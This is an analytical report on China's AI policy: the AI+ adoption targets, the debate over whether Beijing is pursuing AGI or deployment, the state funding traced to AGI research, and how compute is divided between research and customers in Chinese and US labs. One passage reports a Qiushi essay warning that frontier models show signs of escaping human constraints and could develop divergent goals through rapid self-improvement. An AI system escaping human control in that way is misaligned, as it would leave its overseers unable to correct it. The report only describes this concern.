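It is not clear what these are percentages of. The Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), gives a 普及率 (uptake rate) for smart devices, agents "and so on" (等), which leaves the category open. The rate could be a share of people, households, firms or devices. The English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese term is the same in both places.

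Measured uptake could vary widely depending on what is counted. In a hypothetical town where 900 of 1,000 adults own a phone with a built-in AI assistant and five of 50 firms have an agent doing real work, uptake is 90% among adults and 10% among firms. The State Council includes AI phones, connected cars and wearables among its smart devices, so officials could meet a target based on device ownership largely through ordinary phone upgrades.

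The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found no guidance on how to measure uptake. American commentary sometimes makes the target sound firmer and larger than it is. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news outlet Axios, described the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy", which would be far harder than meeting the actual target.

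### How officials and companies respond

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that vague targets matter less in a plan of this kind than they would in a law. He compares such plans to a "call-and-response". Leaders announce that a technology is a priority. Officials across the country understand that doing almost anything about it will help their careers, so they offer subsidies, buy products or let companies run trials. Private firms and investors then rush in, hoping to profit from the favourable treatment.

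After the 2017 plan, for example, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software to track people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks that much of this activity was wasteful, but that the campaign as a whole produced a surge of start-ups and a larger research base. He concedes that nobody can fully separate a plan's effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

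Government bodies have responded to AI+ as expected, at least on paper. The Chongqing Municipal Government's action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), promised 70% uptake by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80% by 2027, although no one had defined what the percentage measured. Nationally, MIIT (2026) and several other agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing. The plan, which Georgetown University's CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 model enterprises.

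If plans work as signals, what they emphasise can affect where resources go. Sheehan expects AI+ to be the party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise scarce money, chips, talent and official attention. He infers that applications are probably the leadership's top priority. This is the best argument from official texts for the "deployment first" view, because it explains how the wording of a plan could change what people do.

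It also depends on a strong response, which Sheehan gives reasons to doubt. Local governments have less to spend, with government revenue falling from about 25% of the economy in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Investors trust official enthusiasm less since the crackdown on technology companies. A weak response would slow diffusion, but it would also mean that diffusion draws fewer resources from other uses.

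The response can also include research. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year plan issued in July, repeats the national target of 90% by 2030 and calls for major breakthroughs in core technologies.

### From the Five-Year Plan to an "intelligence explosion"

By VandeHei's count, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan. It also has a chapter on computing power. AI has clearly become a higher priority, but the count doesn't distinguish research from deployment, and both need computing power. Kendra Schaefer reads the plan as a sign that export controls are pushing the government to get more from the hardware it has. That would explain the attention to computing even if the government hasn't decided against pursuing AGI.

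Xi returned to the subject in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech, centers on his comparison of AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. Xi wanted the horse to run both fast and steadily. He talked about smart devices reaching ordinary homes and asked how people should get along with machines once the machines begin to think.

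*Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, was much blunter in November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide published under the pen name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" (a very rapid rise in ability, usually through recursive self-improvement), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

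Translating the Chinese phrase 智能爆发 is also a problem. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The rest of the essay favours the stronger meaning. It describes AI as able to improve through its own repeated efforts, and says the most advanced agents show signs of continuing self-evolution.

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were describing. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) noted that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating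 trend. VandeHei's claim that same month that China does not worry about "humanity-ending rogue AI" was already doubtful, and it is now plainly wrong if "China" includes the party's own journal.

ChinaTalk's Believer argued in early 2025 that only people who believe in truly transformative AI have reason to fear that it will wipe out humanity. By that logic, the *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that at least some people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, and evidence against the idea that the party sees AI only as better factory software.

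However, the essay contains no plan to build the technology it warns about. It is about international rules and sets no goals for Chinese research or deployment. 青原 recommends safety testing, emergency systems and firm human control, along with room for companies to experiment and full use of AI in the real economy, and does not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. But Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published on the journal's website 11 days later, kept the warning in full.

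### Two readings of the same passages

Jamestown's view is that AGI has become central to Chinese strategy, with deployment as its partner. The contrary view has several versions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, argued in 2025 that Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. They also saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. ChinaTalk reached a similar verdict on government policy. The two sides are often looking at the same words:

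| Passage | Reading that finds AGI | Reading that finds other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| References to general AI and generalisation in the 2017 plan | Jamestown Foundation: general intelligence became a core research target | ChinaTalk's Skeptic: Beijing's priorities were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation |
| The Politburo's 2023 statement on 通用人工智能 | ChinaTalk's Believer: a shift toward serious long-term AGI ambitions | ChinaTalk's Skeptic: general-purpose AI, probably large language models |
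| Targets for agents and devices in AI+ | Jamestown Foundation: "applied AGI" is now a national benchmark | Sheehan: roughly today's AI, applied to the party's economic, social and political goals |
| Support for both research and deployment | Jamestown Foundation: two inseparable parts of one strategy | The Wire China: economic development is the long-term goal, and adoption serves it |

Jamestown's reading of the AI+ targets is the weakest part of its case. A simple agent that books restaurant tables would count towards the 70% target, and calling that "applied AGI" makes the term nearly meaningless. Jamestown also reports that the State Council wants companies with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the State Council's own phrase refers only to AI. Because MIIT's June 2025 meeting discussed general-purpose (通用) and specialised (专用) models, Jamestown concludes that AGI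 had entered the core of industrial strategy. A general-purpose large model may be a step towards AGI, but wanting factories to use one does not mean the ministry has adopted AGI as a goal.

Jamestown does not mention the April 2023 Politburo meeting, which would have been its best evidence. But the meeting also complicates the story of AGI moving steadily from an implicit aim to an explicit one, because the Politburo used the term in 2023 and the State Council left it out of a much longer and more detailed plan two years later.

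Jamestown has better evidence for rejecting the idea that China cares only about applications. Leaders called for frontier research in 2017, in 2018 and twice in 2025, and they did not describe deployment as a substitute for it in any of those texts. ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that AI+ means "AI + literally anything but AGI". That seems too strong given the plan that appeared some months later, which includes items on model architecture and giant clusters.

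Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make the stronger case about government targets, but their headline claim that China is not racing towards AGI goes further than their evidence. The lack of a government target doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba is trying to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that US companies were racing to AGI while the Trump administration seemed sceptical about it.

They also report that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. That would help explain why the State Council supports "multi-path" research rather than relying only on ever larger language models. Leaders who share this view might want AGI eventually but see no reason for a crash programme now. The *Qiushi* essay is a reason to check whether advisers still hold this view, since it describes rapid self-improvement as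 a danger governments should already be preparing for.

Sheehan is right that AI+ pays relatively little attention to frontier AI. His inference that leaders prioritize deployment is reasonable but less certain, because deployment requires more public instruction than frontier research does. Thousands of local officials, hospitals and factories need to know what the leadership wants, whereas officials can directly contact the few labs that do frontier research. Leaders who cared equally about both would probably still publish a long plan about deployment.

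### Hidden programmes and missing budgets

The China analyst Julian Gewirtz has raised the more troubling possibility that the public emphasis on applications may be meant to hide a serious AGI effort. Sheehan considers this reasonable and says it can't be ruled out, but argues that the party would still be directing its largest public push, and the scarce resources that go with it, towards applications.

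That reply is a good argument against the idea that AI+ is a pretence. Leaders who wanted officials everywhere to fund AGI would have to tell them so, and telling them to buy agents and farm drones instead would waste a great deal of money. The reply is weaker against the possibility of a small secret programme running alongside a sincere public one, which reading more public plans can't rule out. Better evidence of such a programme would be a large computing cluster with no obvious customers, unusual chip purchases or prominent researchers who stop publishing.

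Official texts are good evidence of what leaders want others to do. The State Council asked for both deployment and basic research, but an ambitious official has a reason to favour deployment. A mayor can report progress against the 70% and 90% targets, even though they are poorly defined, but not against an instruction to "strengthen basic AI theoretical research".

The texts contain almost nothing on whether deployment diverts money or chips from leading labs. In AI+, the State Council calls for more public funding, long-term investment and government procurement, but doesn't give amounts or divide the money between research and deployment. It also wants larger computing clusters, but doesn't specify their size, who should have access or how much of their time should go to training.

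## State money for AGI research in China

Officials can mention AGI in a plan without funding it, so public spending is better evidence of their priorities. Some Chinese public bodies pay for work they call AGI research, but the amounts that outsiders can trace to it are small. The enormous sums reported in headlines are for the AI industry as a whole.

### An institute devoted to AGI

The clearest example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIGAI recruited about 30 leading scientists who had studied at American and British universities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, formerly of UCLA, told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and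 its first satellite.

BIGAI has chosen to study how people think rather than build large language models. It wants a system that can do many tasks after seeing few examples, an approach it calls "small data, big task". Its best-known result is Tong Tong, a simulated girl who looks three or four years old and whom BIGAI calls the world's first AGI agent. Chatbots can already pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, so Zhu's team designed its own exam, the Tong test. Tong Tong is weak evidence that the approach is close to human-level ability, because its makers judge it by their own exam.

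BIGAI's budget is hard to determine. The World Robot Conference's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute as a "new-type research and development institution", a category that the city's science commission supports without listing each institute's share. The commission (北京市科学技术委员会, 2026) raised its 2026 budget by 8.9%, to 10.34 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion at 2026 exchange rates), partly to give these institutions more money. The budget also covers other fields, such as drug development. If BIGAI received as much as a tenth of the budget, it would get about $150 million a year from the city. By comparison, Beijing's AI industry raised more than 95 billion yuan ($14 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

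Nearly all of BIGAI's spending counts as AGI research if judged by intent, but very little of it is frontier research, because BIGAI doesn't build the kind of model that now leads the field.

### The megaproject and its successor

The science ministry's AI "megaproject", launched to carry out the 2017 plan, is smaller than its name suggests. In its first call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), the ministry offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. It offered 560 million for 22 tasks in its 2020 guide, 534 million for 21 in the 2021 guide and 472 million for 16 in the 2022 guide. The four calls total about 2.4 billion yuan ($350 million) for 75 tasks, slightly more than the $300 million that ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited. The ministry offered an average of less than $5 million per task, and in 2018 and 2020 it expected each project to last three to five years and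 let up to ten institutions share it.

The ministry also moved towards applications. In 2018 its grants came under three headings: basic theory, shared technologies, and sensors and chips. By 2021 two of the four headings were for applications, one in the economy and one in public administration. Most applied projects that year had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan of the grant, while theory projects did not. Theorists therefore didn't need to find a commercial partner, but each yuan granted for applications brought in more outside money than a yuan granted for theory.

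Some of this money went to basic research. In 2022, for example, the ministry set aside 40 million yuan for young scientists working on AI theory, with up to 5 million (about $725,000) for each project. A grant of that size can pay for mathematical research or a small experiment, but not for training a frontier model.

The successor programme made its first open call in June 2026. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), from the programme's office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室), sets six two-year tasks. The first is on AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. This is nearer to the frontier than traffic management, although the office wants agents specialised in particular sciences. The programme still spreads the work out, allowing each project up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, the same limits as in 2018, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National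 Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026).

The industry ministry's planned clusters of 1,024 chips were on a similar scale. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, puts the computing power of the American developer xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at roughly 190,000 H100s. Even if each of the ministry's chips had matched an H100, one of its clusters would have had less than a hundredth of that power. Researchers could use such a cluster to test ideas or train small models.

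### Local AGI programmes

Beijing's city government was the first to build a set of policies around AGI, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In May 2023 it promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, build open training datasets and pay for research on large-model algorithms. It also wanted researchers to explore new routes to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes the measures as an attempt to ease shortages of computing power and data, which would help frontier labs directly. But the city also wanted AI used in medicine, finance and self-driving cars, and the policy package it issued in July 2026 is about AI agents.

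The inland province of Anhui had a plan for general AI from 2023 to 2025. One of its main events was a competition for *applications* of general AI, which drew more than 300 teams. Winners could get financing, and some could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in Anhui. This looks more like a way to attract companies than a research programme. Shanghai's AGI tasks of April 2025 are closer to research, since the first was to build computing facilities, datasets and models for training robots.

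A more recent example shows that funding labelled as AGI research can go to applied work. Jiangsu province's *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026) lists breakthroughs in the key technologies of 通用人工智能 (AGI) as an aim, but offers money for industry-specific models, agents and robots. One winner has to build a model that is at least 20% more accurate than a general model on the same industry data, which an American lab would call product work.

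Some of the largest local figures are not budgets. The 100 billion yuan in Beijing's 2025 robotics plan, for example, is the size the city hopes its robot industry will reach (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *China's Embodied AI*).

### A trillion yuan for the whole industry

The really large sums come from a state bank and two national funds. ChinaTalk and American Affairs give these totals:

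| Programme | Announced amount | Period | Purpose | What could count as frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China's AI programme | 1 trillion yuan ($145 billion) | Five years from January 2025 | Loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing for the whole AI industry | Computing centres and model developers; share unknown |
| Third national chip fund | $47 billion | Invested deal by deal | Chip manufacturing in China | Nothing directly |
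| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) | Invested deal by deal | AI companies, with matching money from provinces | Any stakes in frontier labs |

The Bank of China's programme amounts to about $29 billion a year if the bank spreads it evenly. That is about a thirtieth of the $828 billion that five American companies could spend in 2026. The programme also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and some of it is insurance, which doesn't pay for chips.

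The bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight national hubs as a priority, so part of the money could pay for training models. ChinaTalk's Skeptic doubts that cautious state banks will take a risk on AGI. They might still lend for a data centre, because they could repossess the building and its chips, while failed research into a new kind of model would leave them nothing to recover.

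The chip fund doesn't pay for AI research, but it may matter more to Chinese labs than all the AGI grants together. If it succeeds, Chinese firms will have more chips for both doing research and serving customers, which would weaken any trade-off between the two. Beijing has economic and military reasons to want those chips anyway, so the fund is weak evidence of Beijing's interest in AGI.

State investment funds can support frontier research by buying stakes in a lab, as several did with the model developer Zhipu in March 2025. The money pays for whatever Zhipu does, including serving customers as well as research.

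### Robots and cities as a route to AGI

CSET's researchers would call this accounting too narrow because it treats large language models as the only serious route to AGI. They agree with Schmidt that a narrow focus on language models in pursuit of AGI is distracting American companies, but argue that China is pursuing AGI and deployment at the same time and backing several routes to AGI. Besides language models, these include brain-inspired AI, systems that link brains to computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

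Public money supports these alternatives. In March 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026) invited proposals in more than 30 areas of brain science and brain-inspired research, for projects that can run until December 2030. Another of its programmes supports work on why deep learning works and on general methods that need less labelled data (*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, 2026).

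The argument about embodied AI has the most bearing on deployment. Language models learn about the world from what people have written and recorded, while a robot can test its predictions directly. If a robot grips a cup too hard and breaks it, its sensors record what happened, the model changes its estimate of how much force to use, and every robot running the same model can use the new estimate. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a March 2026 ChinaTalk essay by Qian, reports that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes this as a closed loop in which the model predicts what will happen, the robot acts, and the result trains the model again.

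If this is right, factory robots are also collecting data for AGI research, so the same money can pay for both deployment and research. Whole cities could also serve both purposes. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*. Wuhan has since begun to introduce a "large social simulator" that is supposed to improve production and social life while leading to AGI.

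The idea has prominent supporters, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and it now appears in national policy. Qian points out that the 15th Five-Year Plan encourages embodied AI and tells researchers to explore paths to 通用人工智能, which the plan treats separately from general-purpose large models. "AGI" is therefore a more natural translation there than in most earlier texts.

#### What the route has produced

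So far it has mostly produced better tools for making robots. Hannas and colleagues list RoboMIND, a shared dataset from Beijing's state-backed humanoid robot centre, and a Shanghai simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with one codebase. Local governments have also paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise tasks, partly under remote human control. The Beijing centre raised more than 700 million yuan ($100 million) from state-backed funds and Baidu in February 2026, according to Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026).

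The embodied route to AGI requires that practice with physical objects make a model better at law, mathematics and other non-physical work, but none of these results shows that it does. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and that much of the research may only make robots more useful. By their count, Tsinghua University, the most productive institution, published 43 papers on embodied AI between January 2022 and September 2025, a modest output for a supposed national path to AGI.

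Part of CSET's case is also weaker now than in 2025, when Hannas and colleagues stressed the limited reasoning of language models. METR has since found that models without bodies are speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A robot body may still help in reaching AGI, but it is harder to argue that one is necessary.

Qian adds two reasons for caution. The physical loop is much slower than software that improves software, because a robot has to wait for physical events to happen. A country short of chips also has an incentive to prefer a theory in which chips matter less. Chinese scientists may sincerely believe the theory, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of its popularity comes from the shortage.

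Officials have reasons besides AGI to pay for robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists economic growth and military power among the perceived benefits, and AGI only as a possible one. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) cites China's sluggish economy and ageing population. Provinces would probably invest in robot companies even if nobody had connected robots with AGI.

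#### What an American lab would count

An American lab would count some of this state-funded work as AGI research. Google DeepMind also builds world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, so it would count a Chinese project to build one general "brain" for many kinds of robot. It would not count an industrial park, a standards committee or a factory making robots of an existing design. CSET has shown that the state supports several routes to AGI, but not how much of the money goes to research on any of them.

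Counting by label can also miss AGI-related research. According to Qian, state-backed labs present such work as a contribution to AI+ because officials want to hear that. The Shanghai Innovation Institute cited the AI+ adoption targets when it described a system that feeds records of its own tool use back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. This work is closer to what American labs mean by recursive self-improvement than Jiangsu's industry models are, even though Jiangsu used the AGI label and the institute did not.

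### Strained local budgets

Local governments pay for much of this, and many are short of money. For decades they relied on selling land to developers, and that income fell with the housing market. Sheehan reports that some have resorted to not paying employees and contractors. The Ministry of Finance (财政部) named property, weak prices and trade disruption among the pressures on the public finances in its budget report, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026).

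The strain continued into 2026. In the first four months of the year, local spending rose only 0.7%, and China's total public spending on science and technology fell 1.8%, to 290.1 billion yuan (Liu [刘], 2026, *前四个月我国科学技术支出2901亿元*). Four months is a short period, though, and payments may have come later. But the central government planned to raise its own science spending by 10% over the full year, to 426.4 billion yuan ($62 billion) (Asia News Network, 2026, *China’s sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*). Basic research is to receive more emphasis (Chen Yikan, 2026, *China’s Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*).

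The squeeze on public budgets probably hurts deployment more than frontier research. Deployment across the economy depends on hospitals and towns in poor provinces buying software and running trials, and they lack the cash. The leading labs are mostly in rich cities such as Beijing, where revenue grew by 4.8% in 2025, to 668 billion yuan, according to *关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告* (Han 韩, 2026).

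Local governments also waste money by copying one another. Money spent on a redundant data centre, for example, helps neither AI deployment nor AGI research. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Cities that do have money often reward applications more generously. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek, gives a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to American Affairs. Beijing's E-Town development zone (北京经开区) offers up to 10 million yuan a year for public AI platforms. It limited the 2026 offer to platforms that help businesses grow or develop standards, according to *2026年支持人工智能公共创新平台建设专项奖励办事指南* (2026).

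### Who gets public computing power

Many cities issue computing vouchers, which typically pay 30% to 60% of a company's bill for renting chips. American Affairs says they are mainly for training models, and Shanghai covers as much as 80% of training fees. But training includes adapting an existing model to read X-rays or inspect car parts, so the vouchers don't necessarily favour research over serving customers.

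The size of the vouchers suggests that ordinary firms are the main users. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. If a chip like the H100 rents for $2 an hour, $200,000 pays for 1,000 chips for about four days. That helps a start-up adapt someone else's model, but it is far too little to train a frontier model. Beijing pays 40% of the bill for Chinese chips and 30% for foreign ones, so its vouchers also subsidize Chinese chipmakers.

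Public computing centres have a similar problem of scale. Guizhou, a poor province that has specialised in data centres, will reach computing power equal to about 47,000 H100s in 2026, according to a projection in American Affairs. It has more than 50 data centres, so the average is below 1,000 H100 equivalents per centre. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which works best when they are in one place. Scattered chips are better suited to answering users and to smaller jobs.

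The government is trying to link these centres. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, describe a national network that pools capacity across provinces to reduce idle capacity, and warn of emerging overcapacity. There are no national figures on how the pooled capacity is divided between researchers and firms applying AI. But where chips sit idle, customers are not crowding out researchers. Frontier labs need large numbers of good chips in one place, which many public centres can't offer.

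### What the spending record shows and misses

The visible spending supports a modest version of the "both at once" view. The Chinese state funds more than one approach to AGI research, but the grants are small and much of the work is outside large language models. Far more money is available for chips, data centres and applications. There is little evidence that this money would otherwise have gone to frontier labs, since much of it comes from banks, industrial funds and local governments that want factories and jobs.

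The large totals are probably too high, partly because the same money can be counted twice. Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion yuan, of which a national fund pays 200 million, the province 200 million and a state bank the rest. If the province announces the whole project while the fund and the bank each announce their own part, the announcements add up to 1.8 billion yuan. Some announced money may also never be spent. The Bank of China's trillion yuan is a promise of finance, and the bank can lend it only if it finds suitable borrowers.

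CSET found a similar gap when it estimated the state's spending on AI research and development in 2018. It put the figure at a few billion dollars, not the tens of billions some people had assumed, and thought most of the money went to applied work. It had low to moderate confidence in the estimate and warned that the totals for state investment funds might be inflated.

Secrecy creates the opposite error. CSET's estimate was weakest for defence, which is among the aims of the megaproject's successor. The successor's 2026 call covers only "open" projects, so there may be others that are not public. A secret AGI programme would not appear in any of these figures, whereas governments have good reason to publicise deployment. The published record therefore probably makes the state's preference for deployment look stronger than it is, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

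## How Chinese labs divide computing power between customers and research

Public budgets can't show whether serving customers takes chips away from research, because companies decide that internally. The most direct statement from inside a Chinese lab came on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times "ours" and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. In the translation published in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that for his side "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

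Lin's account is what we would expect if customers' needs were crowding out research, and he was in a position to know. But he was describing one team and gave no figure. "Delivery" also covers more than inference. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, another account of the panel, reports him saying that most compute goes to current projects, which could include training. Lin said at the same conference that phone makers had found one Qwen model too big and another too small, and had asked for a size in between. Training a model to meet such a request uses compute for customers, but it isn't inference.

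Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, gave a different reason why Chinese labs do less next-generation research. He said that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce it within months, but few want to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether an answer exists. If Yao is right, a lab that moved chips from serving customers to research might use them for less risky projects.

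### How much American labs spend on customers

American labs do put a great deal of compute into research, as Lin said, but they also have customers to serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and other inputs to AI, starts where it can from the electrical power that a developer reports using, and works out how many chips that power could run. These are its estimates for December 2025:

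| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI gives a split between research and customers only for OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training new models. In 2024 research had the larger share.

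Customers therefore took a growing share of OpenAI's computing power, but the amount used for research did not shrink. OpenAI's total rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Half of the later total, about 870,000, is more than twice what OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2024. A growing customer share suggests that customers are crowding out research only if the total would have grown anyway, and OpenAI's total grew partly because it had customers.

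Google is a closer match for Alibaba, since both companies run a cloud business as well as a frontier lab. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and says roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Like Lin's team, Google's researchers compete with customers for chips, but Google has far more chips than Alibaba.

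### How many chips China has

China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than OpenAI alone uses. This figure follows from two estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The first is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The second, based on customs records, is that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Since 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, a 10% share is also 2 million.

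The five American labs together had about 6.1 million, three times as much as all of China. China's 2 million also has to serve Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, many smaller developers and all the provincial data centres. Even if one Chinese lab had a tenth of that, OpenAI would have had almost nine times as much.

For the two countries overall, the ratio is about seven to one, slightly below the low end of Lin's range. Even that may overstate the gap, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that put this rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would add about 50% to the 2 million inside China.

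#### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The size of individual data centres matters for training too. One of the largest in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units on and around each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were there, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

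Each 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

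The pictures can't show who uses the chips. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of customer, and Huawei designed its servers for both training and inference. Even if Huawei gave the whole campus to one lab for research alone, that lab would have less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI was devoting to research at the end of 2025.

Horinger also helps explain how labs can be short of chips while public data centres are partly idle. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus had received only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Many of the others are probably in clusters too small for frontier training.

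### What Zhipu and MiniMax spend

Zhipu and another Chinese start-up, MiniMax, are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so more is public about their costs than about those of DeepSeek or the Qwen team. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

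Zhipu and MiniMax both use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, the long runs that produce a model for release. In an experiment, a lab might train a small model to see whether a new design is worth using in a large one. A company that only copied American methods and sold the results would need few such experiments. Both start-ups evidently do a good deal of their own research, and serving customers has not displaced it.

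This comparison doesn't contradict Lin, because it covers two kinds of research spending and leaves out the cost of serving users. It does suggest that Alibaba may be unusual. Lin said that much of his team's work was tied to Alibaba Cloud, whose customers are very diverse, and start-ups without a cloud business have fewer such obligations. No measured split of computing power between research and customers is available for any Chinese lab, so whether Alibaba is unusual remains uncertain.

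### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lab has 1 unit of compute and uses 80% of it to serve customers, which leaves 0.2 units for research. An American lab has 10 units and uses 50% for customers, which leaves 5. The American lab then has 25 times as much compute for research. Its larger total accounts for a factor of 10, and the difference in how the labs split their compute accounts for a factor of 2.5.

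If the Chinese lab also used only 50% of its computing power for customers, it would have 0.5 units for research and the gap would be 10-fold. The 25-fold gap is therefore the product of a 10-fold difference in total supply and a 2.5-fold difference in the share left for research.

Two of the three assumptions are close to measured values. OpenAI's even split in 2025 supports the 50%. The 10-fold difference in supply is modest for start-ups, given Anthropic's spending, and a little high for the two countries as a whole. If the true figure were seven, the gap would be 17.5-fold, but allocation would still account for a factor of 2.5. The 80% is only a guess at what Lin meant by "the vast majority", so it is worth trying other values:

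| Chinese lab's customer share | Units left for research | Gap with the American lab | Factor due to allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 12.5-fold | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 25-fold | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 50-fold | 5 |
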